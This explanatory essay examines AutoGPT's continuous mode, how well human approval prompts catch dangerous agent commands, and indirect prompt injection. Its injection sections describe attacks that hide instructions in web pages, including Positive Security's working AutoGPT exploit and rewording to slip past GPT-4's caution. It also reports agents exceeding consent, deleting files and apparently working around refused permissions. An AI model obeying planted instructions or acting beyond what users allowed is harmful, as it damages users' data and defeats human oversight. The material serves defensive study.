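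Nobody appears to have published a count of users who chose continuous mode. AutoGPT ran on people's own computers, so turning the mode on left no public record. The available numbers cover all use of the program. Xiao reports that it gained 44,000 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, within seven days. Pinecone's *Inactive-index policy for Auto-GPT indexes* gives a better sign of actual use. Pinecone, which sells a database that AutoGPT could use as its memory, found many thousands of accounts with an empty index that AutoGPT had created and failed to remove. Those people had at least started the program, but the leftover indexes don't show whether they ran it with supervision or in continuous mode.

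The remaining evidence is personal testimony. In *Known use cases of continuous mode*, part of a Packt handbook on AutoGPT, the author prefers to let the program run continuously, as a personal assistant that reports back or asks only when it needs input. The default commands didn't include one for asking, so such an assistant needed an addition to the program. These accounts show that some people used continuous mode for ordinary work as well as for stunts, but the evidence that it was popular is anecdotal.

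## Does approving each step protect the user?

Continuous mode removed AutoGPT's approval prompt, and how much protection its users lost depends on how well the prompt protected those who kept it. There is no public record of how AutoGPT users responded to the prompts, so most of the evidence comes from later agents, especially Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, Claude Code also asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

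### Four premises

The argument for approving each step rests on four premises:

1. Every consequential action triggers a prompt.
2. The prompt conveys what will happen.
3. The person reads the prompt and judges it.
4. Refusing costs the person little.

If all four premises hold, the user sees each harmful action before it happens, understands it and rejects it. A harmful action can go ahead if any one premise fails, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose each premise held for nine in ten harmful actions, independently of the others. The prompt would then stop about 66 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

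AutoGPT did not meet the first premise, because one approval could cover a whole batch or everything a Python program did as it ran. It also did not meet the second, because a file name or web address reveals little about the code or text behind it. Better software can fix part of both problems, as Kodathala and colleagues tried to do with their approval cards, but the last two premises are about what people do.

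### What developers say they do

Fewer than half of the people in one recent survey say they read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then turned what they had heard into a survey of 115 practitioners. They put the questions about permissions to 107 of them, leaving out those who had never noticed an agent asking. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100, so some people chose more than one answer.)

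A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all much alike and "stopped caring". This decline in attention over many similar prompts is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite older research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that repeated exposure to a warning reduces the attention people give it. Users needn't be lazy for this to happen, because nearly every request is harmless and they come to expect the next one to be harmless too.

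In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible when the risk is obvious from the request, but it works poorly for a request to run clean_data.py, which looks the same whether the file tidies a spreadsheet or deletes everything in a folder.

A larger survey had less encouraging results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they do so often or very often for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

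Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance. Reviewing code doesn't replace checking actions, because a command can delete a folder or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later inspects.

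Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had heard of none. Heavy users might both hear more stories and click more prompts, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. The odds of often approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high in the informed group. The survey doesn't establish why, so it isn't evidence that learning about accidents makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warnings like the one in AutoGPT's README make people read more closely.

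Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may give them something definite to check, or careful developers may be more likely to inspect diffs.

These answers are self-reported by volunteers, and people tend to overstate how attentive they are. Some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents may have done so, since 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully.

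### The study of 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a test that put something dangerous in a prompt to find out whether people read it. The post also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

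The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) decides in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

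| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 110 commands in the middle row got past both the classifier and the tester. Adding one of these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught and about 5 percent of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, so a tired human is a poor backup for it.

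Fatigue is also visible in the same data. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Xiao estimated that a small AutoGPT task took around 50 steps, so a user who approved each one would have reached the lower rate by the end of a single task. Some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic does not explain how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen in each session, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may be the ones who click fast.

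The 13.6 percent rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic makes the product that won, and it published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. The testers also weren't risking their own files. On their own machines, they would have known which folders mattered, and a request to delete one would have alarmed them. They could also have reasoned that nothing in a test environment can do much damage. Knowing about the evaluation might have made them more careful than usual, but it might also have made them keen to finish the task.

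The result also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands blocked by mistake. Without it, a block rate means little, because a reviewer who refused everything would block every dangerous command and still be useless. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent for the classifier, but that figure came from a different test of an earlier version, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the study's human testers.

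Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to judge than most that cause trouble in practice. In the earlier post, the engineers tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let through 17 percent, or about nine. Often it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, means tidying a proposed code change and doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concedes in the post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

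Still, the gap is 75 percentage points. Chance could move the testers' rate by about two points either way, and the weaknesses of the design would have to distort the result enormously to explain the rest. The study is good evidence that people hired to do routine work under a stream of prompts miss most planted dangers, but much weaker evidence about how a developer would guard a database that matters to them.

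Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting but is less controlled, because users chose their own mode. People who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, that alone would make auto mode look better.

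### An experiment outside the company

People did far better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 US residents who don't work in software and had them supervise a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. The day's stated goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

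One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, as in AutoGPT's default mode. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and still allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions, so they were telling the two apart. Their decisions also varied with the stakes. Only 21 percent allowed the agent to post publicly that they were traveling, while 88 percent allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might reasonably welcome. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68 percent of the overreach.

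The study's conditions made the participants' task easier. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the requests were out of line, so anyone who looked would soon have found one to object to, whereas in ordinary use a person might approve hundreds of routine commands before meeting a bad one. The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and nobody stood to lose real money or data. The result shows that ordinary people can judge an agent's actions when the prompts are few and clear.

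Yan's other two groups complicate the idea that people become careless mainly because they see too many prompts. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and left ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, no better than the people who had answered 18 prompts.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They saw about eleven prompts on average and blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved everything by hand. People in this group had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Yan can't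 say why they approved so readily. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already done the screening.

Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control over the agent, although their protection differed. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of whether the approval prompt works.

A session of 18 actions is too short to rule out fatigue, and Anthropic's testers performed worst after fifty. But a builder who only cuts the number of prompts may not get better answers to those that remain.

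### Three dangerous commands in one run

An agent may propose more than one harmful command, especially if a hostile page has misled it or it has misunderstood its task. If a reviewer blocks a share *b* of dangerous commands and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of three dangerous commands gets through is 1 − *b*³. That chance is about 99.7 percent for Anthropic's testers (*b* = 0.136) and about 29.5 percent for the classifier (*b* = 0.89).

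| Reviewer | Share blocked | At least one of three passes | Average number passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all prompts | 13.6% | 99.7% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 99.99% | 2.9 |
| Yan's participants approving every action | 59.6% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 29.5% | 0.3 |

The rows aren't a strict ranking, because Yan's participants faced milder actions. They blocked well over half of them, but would still usually let at least one of three through. The classifier would miss at least one command in nearly a third of runs that contained three dangerous commands. The middle column matters most for irreversible harm, because one leaked password can be as bad as three. The last column suits damage that accumulates, such as unwanted purchases.

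These figures assume that each decision is independent of the others, which is probably false. Some people are more vigilant than others, and a person who has just refused something alarming will look harder at the next request. At the other extreme, if 13.6 percent of people refused every dangerous command and the rest refused none, at least one of the three commands would pass 86.4 percent of the time, not 99.7. If the classifier likewise caught either all three or none, its figure would fall to 11 percent. Anthropic's data can't show where the true rates fall between these limits, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The classifier does better than the human reviewers at both limits.

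### The cost of saying no

To refuse a command in AutoGPT, the user had to end the run or write the agent a comment. Later agents usually let the user refuse one action and continue the run. This is easier, but it leaves the user unsure what the refusal covered.

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working, and it seemed to have found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that this need not have been a breach, because an agent that can't read one file may properly finish the task without it. But the user couldn't tell whether the agent had found a harmless alternative or another way to the forbidden result. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people specify whether they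 are refusing one action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file, for example, usually wants it to stay away from the passwords altogether.

Reading each prompt also takes time, even when the prompt is harmless. Another interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third often approved prompts without much thought because they were rushing to deliver.

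A rough calculation shows why this can be reasonable. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action took about 142 seconds over 18 of them, or eight seconds each. Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous. A user working at that pace would spend about 2.2 hours on a thousand requests and, at that group's 59.6 percent success rate, have a 60 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. That is about 3.7 hours of reading for each danger caught, which is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of years of family photographs but not if it only saves a test file. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and a user who rarely meets a dangerous command cannot learn the real one. Users notice the time spent reading immediately but see the benefit only when a dangerous request appears.

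Many users respond by turning off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off all permission prompts and is the later counterpart of continuous mode. At some point, 62 percent of users have either turned on bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of the active users of the terminal version have written rules that allow some shell commands automatically, and almost all of these rules are broad enough to permit practically anything. The third premise hardly applies to these people, because the prompt never appears.

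### Prompts in reports of lost and leaked files

These failures appear in reports of real accidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which programming agents misused their access to files. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a popular name for bypass mode.) Most reports came from the issue pages of software projects. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a flaw without a demonstrated impact.

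The researchers assigned each of the 290 reports one or more causes. User review was a factor in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so at least six involved both. Mistakes by the model were a cause in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding program in 218.

The uninformative prompts have the same problem as AutoGPT's execute_python_file. In one report, the user approved a routine-looking request to run a script named setup.py, which allowed whatever code the script contained. In another example, Codex asked to run a long chain of shell commands that changed one word in a file outside the project folder. The option it offered was to approve the command and stop being asked about that kind of edit. Few people would understand from the command what they were allowing.

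These counts don't measure how often prompts fail. A user who reads a prompt and refuses it has no reason to post a complaint, so a collection of accidents leaves out the occasions when approval worked. The counts also don't show how many of the 80 people with automatic approval would have stopped the harm if the program had asked them. Going by Anthropic's testers, most would have said yes. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, because an AI agent assigned them across all 290 reports, although the researchers first labeled 100 by hand and later reviewed its output. The study is more useful for explaining why people turn to automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent prompts which say little about effects drive users to allow everything. The third premise therefore fails partly because the second does, since people won't keep studying messages that don't help them decide.

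### In defense of the prompt

The approval rate of 97 percent proves very little by itself, because most of the commands that an agent proposes are harmless, as Anthropic grants, and should be approved. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands and a person who approved everything without looking would approve 100 percent, so nobody could tell the two apart from their approval rates. The case against human review has to rest on tests with known dangers, such as Anthropic's and Yan's, and their results differ on how bad human review is.

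When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language, appears once, and concerns something users have an opinion about. They can also reject it without losing any work. This suggests that the low refusal rate for single commands has more to do with what users are shown than with a general willingness to agree.

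However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design or because it would take too long, not because they have spotted a danger. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent then has to follow it, and AutoGPT did not have to. The difference between 39 and 3 percent is a reason to focus the user's attention on larger decisions, provided that something else makes the agent follow them.

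A user can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it, rather than approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows a shift in this direction among more experienced users of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

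Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, not a loss of vigilance. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Developers surveyed in the autumn described the same habit. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent.

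The Decoder was less impressed by the same data, writing in a subheading of *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still went uninterrupted. The increase also comes from comparing newcomers with people who had stayed for hundreds of sessions, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

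The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had all the help they needed and wanted to take over. Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), while 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People interrupt largely to steer the agent, and interruption works well for that. Someone who sees the agent heading toward the wrong result loses a few minutes by stopping it.

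Stopping a dangerous action in time is harder. The user has to be watching, understand the output, and react faster than the program. Claude Code's longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January, and a developer who left it running that long was probably doing something else for most of the time. Automation research cited by Wu and colleagues finds that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Anthropic's data on its wider business customers show a similar pattern, with some form of human involvement in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on the most complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot.

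Interrupting the agent also comes too late when a single step does all the harm. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes in Zhong and colleagues' collection, 40 percent caused damage that could not be fully repaired, for example to personal files without a backup. Another 29 percent took substantial effort to fix. Recovery was easy in the remaining 31 percent, often because the project kept earlier versions of its files. In those cases, a user who noticed the mistake a minute later was about as well off as one who had refused the action at the prompt.

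## Hidden instructions in fetched web pages

A harmful command can come from the model's own mistake or from an outsider who deliberately puts instructions where the agent will read them. AutoGPT's users regularly sent it to web pages written by strangers, and the model had no reliable way to tell a page's text from its user's instructions.

### What indirect prompt injection is

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model then follows the instructions as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, about a month before AutoGPT's release. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that connecting a model to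 a search engine or a mailbox blurs the line between data and instructions, because both reach the model as text. A later revision of the paper mentions Auto-GPT among the projects moving toward more autonomy.

They tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on small applications they built, which used prepared content in place of real websites and mailboxes. In one Bing Chat session, a user asked about the next day's weather, and the chatbot then began asking about the user's work and name. The planted text gave the model only a goal, and the model generated the conversation itself. The attack on Copilot was less reliable, and it was much less effective in larger programs.

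Users also attack models directly, for example by talking a chatbot into an answer its developer has forbidden. In indirect injection, however, the user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual, so checking the user's messages doesn't reveal the attack. When Greshake and colleagues were writing, Bing Chat ended a session if the user entered text designed to bypass its rules, but the model followed such text when it came from a web page.

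A model can also become better at resisting injected instructions without becoming better at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every injection test the company published. When tested as an agent, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

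Indirect injection also differs from an ordinary software bug, which developers can fix by correcting the faulty code, as AutoGPT's developers did when they stopped control codes from reaching the user's screen. During an injection, every part of the program can work as designed. AutoGPT fetches the page, adds the result to the conversation, receives a valid command from the model and runs it. A new release could not simply fix the problem because there was no faulty code to correct.

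Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applies the security term "confused deputy" to prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the victim's files or accounts, but tricks a program that does, the confused deputy, into misusing that access.

### Why AutoGPT was exposed

The agent loop made AutoGPT useful by letting it act on what it looked up. But the loop also let text written by strangers influence what it did next, and a page could keep influencing it for several turns because the text stayed in the conversation.

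Besides the commands that read web pages, the search command returned short descriptions of its results, which Positive Security considered another way for outside text to reach the agent. It checked whether an attacker could buy a place in the results. The command was named "google" but used DuckDuckGo by default, and it returned no sponsored results in its tests, so an attacker would have needed a page that ranked well for some search or a user who named the page in the task.

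Hidden instructions were dangerous in AutoGPT because, unlike in the original BabyAGI, the model that read text written by strangers could also request commands that ran Python.

Users could not protect themselves by looking at the page first, because a page can show a person and a program different text. Positive Security built its test page to look harmless to human visitors while AutoGPT received the hidden text.

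### What the summary filtered out

AutoGPT had one obstacle to this attack. Its browse_website command normally sent a page's text to a language model to be summarized, and the program added the summary, rather than the page's own words, to the main conversation. This saved space in the model's small short-term memory, which was probably the developers' reason for doing it.

Positive Security found that the summarizing of web pages was by far the biggest difficulty in passing specific instructions to AutoGPT through a website. A summary keeps the gist of a text but not its exact wording, and one changed character can stop code from working. An attacker who wanted AutoGPT to run particular code therefore needed that code to survive the summary.

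The protection was incomplete. The summarizer was itself a language model, so hostile text on a page could influence what it wrote. Willison had warned in April that when developers pass one model's output to another, the output can carry injected instructions along. AutoGPT also passed on a small part of each page word for word, next to the summary. Even an accurate summary would not have been safe, since an accurate summary of a page full of instructions includes those instructions.

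When the planted instructions involved downloading and running further code, GPT-4 sometimes replaced the risky step with a safer one. The researchers then expressed the same operation in another form, and the model never objected. They concluded that GPT-4 had learned from its training data to avoid one notorious programming habit and did not understand the danger of its situation. They inferred this from the model's behavior, but whatever the cause, its caution did not protect users once the operation was reworded.

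### The result of June 2023

Positive Security began its tests on 7 June 2023 with AutoGPT 0.4.0, running in Docker with the default settings. The task was to summarize the text on a website the researchers controlled, but AutoGPT also ran their code.

The attack worked at first, but not reliably. The researchers write that it was "trivially easy" to get the model to attempt what they wanted, but quite hard to get it to follow specific instructions without errors. After they spent about a day improving the text on the page, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. After versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 came out on 19 June, they adapted the attack to the new command that saved and ran code in one step.

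A day's work by skilled people is a small obstacle, especially since an attacker would need to do it only once. The same page could then work against anyone who ran the same version with similar settings. The researchers don't say how many runs the success rate is based on, and they measured it on their own page with a task that led straight to it. The rate therefore shows how often the attack worked once AutoGPT was reading the page, not how many users were at risk. The researchers report no attacks on real users.

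The attack also required the user's authorization, which could be a single "y", a batch approval or continuous mode. In the last two cases, the code ran before the user could refuse it.

Summarizing a web page does not require writing a program, so any request to run code during that task was suspicious. A user who approved commands one at a time had a good chance of noticing the problem, even without knowing Python. An approval prompt should catch this kind of harmful command, provided the user is still thinking about the task when it appears.

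Combining the attack's success rate with approval rates from later studies gives a rough idea of how much depended on the user. This calculation assumes that AutoGPT runs the attacker's code 90 percent of the time when nobody objects, as in continuous mode. If users had approved the command as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous ones (86.4 percent), the attack would have succeeded about 78 percent of the time. With the 40.4 percent approval rate of the people in Yan's experiment who judged every action, it would have succeeded about 36 percent of the time. Both studies used other agents and other actions, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for AutoGPT.

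At this stage, the attacker's code was still inside whatever environment AutoGPT used for Python. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker had to exploit other flaws, which the developers fixed.

### A model that reads and a model that acts

Two months before these tests, Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had proposed a design that would keep hostile text away from the model that chooses actions. He considered human approval the best defense available in April 2023 but expected it to fail because of approval fatigue.

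His proposal uses two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The ordinary program, the controller, carries out the privileged model's requests and stores untrusted text under labels such as $VAR1. Willison's example is a request to summarize an email. For a web page, the steps would be these:

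1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks it to fetch the page.
2. The controller fetches the page, stores the text as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

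The privileged model receives the labels but never the page or the summary. If the page contains hostile instructions, only a model that can't run anything reads them. The worst that model can do in this task is write a false or misleading summary.

Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model's answer may go to the privileged model if the controller can check it completely, for example when the answer must be one of a fixed set of categories. A hostile page could still cause the quarantined model to choose the wrong category, but none of the page's own text could reach the privileged model this way.

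He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using a misleading summary to persuade the user to do something foolish, such as copying private data into a stranger's website.

A further weakness appears when untrusted text supplies a detail of the action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a colleague's new address in an email and send a report there. The privileged model can plan both steps without reading the email, but whoever wrote the email decides where the report goes. In a note added in April 2025, Willison says that a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found a potential flaw in his proposal and described a much more developed system,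 CaMeL.

### Could the two-model design have fitted AutoGPT?

Positive Security concluded that it could not, because AutoGPT's core idea was that the output of one command should influence the next. The conclusion is right for AutoGPT as a whole, but it is too strong for many of the tasks people gave it, including the one in the researchers' demonstration.

That task was to summarize a website, almost the same as Willison's example. Nothing on the page had to influence the next command, because the only step left was to show the user the summary. The AutoGPT call that summarized a page had no access to commands, much like the quarantined model in Willison's design. But AutoGPT then put the summary into the conversation of the model that did have access to commands, which Willison's design forbids.

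Whether the split fits depends on how much the acting model has to learn from the text.

| Task | What the acting model needs from the pages | Does the split fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a page for the user | Nothing | Yes |
| Sort twenty pages into folders by topic | One label per page, from a fixed list | Yes, if the controller checks each label |
| Find the cheapest of several products | A price for each, and which page it came from | Mostly, though a page can lie about its price |
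| Find out online why a program fails, then repair it | Explanations and code in free text | No |

The researchers' objection holds for the last row, which describes what made AutoGPT attractive. A user gave it a broad goal and expected it to work out the steps as it went. When clean_data.py failed because a library was missing, AutoGPT looked for advice and acted on it. A model that could see only the label $VAR1 could not have worked out what to do next. The controller could have offered it a fixed list of common errors to choose from, but someone would have had to write the list, and the agent would have been stuck whenever the answer was not on it.

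Using the split for some tasks also means someone has to decide which tasks qualify, and AutoGPT did not require its users to do this. A user's goals could start with writing a summary and end with writing a program. A builder could have asked the user to choose between a restricted research mode and an open-ended one, but the demonstration would have been less impressive.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defenses rely on the current class of language models. It focuses instead on more limited agents that can do useful work and still resist injection. C1, whose agents can approve access requests, describes such a system in its own product. Its quarantined agents turn free text into structured fields, and the agents with real powers see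 only those fields. C1 says that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go". That is plausible for a narrow job with a known set of fields, though a hijacked agent could presumably still fill in a field falsely.

### Newer models resist better

Developers have meanwhile trained models to ignore planted instructions, and the published results have improved quickly. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark for indirect injection. Its researchers and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the United States and Britain also wrote a report on a large public competition on the subject (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the benchmark results that Anthropic published in July, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

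| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for a single attempt was 0.5 percent with Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent with Opus 5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

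These figures are not directly comparable with Positive Security's 90 percent, which came from one attack refined for one program. But the difference from 2023 is too large to be explained by testing methods alone. AutoGPT with GPT-4 usually followed the instructions hidden in a well-prepared page, while the best models of 2026 usually don't.

Repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, 15 independent attempts at 0.2 percent would give 3.0 percent, but the measured figure is 2.0 percent. The gap was much wider for the older Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got past that model in 4.7 percent of single attempts and 63 percent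 of the time within 100 attempts, whereas independent attempts would have given 99 percent.

In some situations, agents therefore seem to resist nearly every attempt, while in others they fail early. This helps users whose tasks fall in the first group, but it also helps attackers, who can look for the weak situations. A low success rate also offers less protection against an attacker with no particular target. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and each has a 0.2 percent chance of obeying it, about 20 will.

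How often an attack succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 in May, an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09 percent once Anthropic had added its safeguards. In a web browser, about 31 percent of attacks on the same model succeeded before safeguards engaged. An agent like AutoGPT reads pages and writes code in one run, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence about its overall risk.

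Safeguards around a model can contribute more to security than the model itself. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0 percent with the model alone, 7.6 percent with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The improved safeguards cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, from 13.8 to 2.0 percent, making it safer than Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

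By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the result with some enthusiasm, but also mentions OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The result is strong but leaves room for failures. If the scenarios were independent samples of what the agent meets in practice, a true attack success rate as high as 2.3 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also choose their pages deliberately, so the test scenarios may not be representative.

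### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode found a success rate of 0.00 percent over 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and that an outside researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries. Both results can be correct because the researcher used an attack that the company's test had not included.

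*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten published defenses against both a fixed list of attacks and attacks that adapt. Its test program adjusts each attack according to whether the previous one succeeded, which any outsider could observe, so it needs no access to the model's inner workings. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injected instructions, blocked every attack on the fixed list, but 28.0 percent of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Some defenses held up, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do rather than trying to recognize hostile text.

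*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more collected attacks. A large collection may contain thousands of versions of the same trick, so a developer who counts attacks may overestimate what the model has learned.

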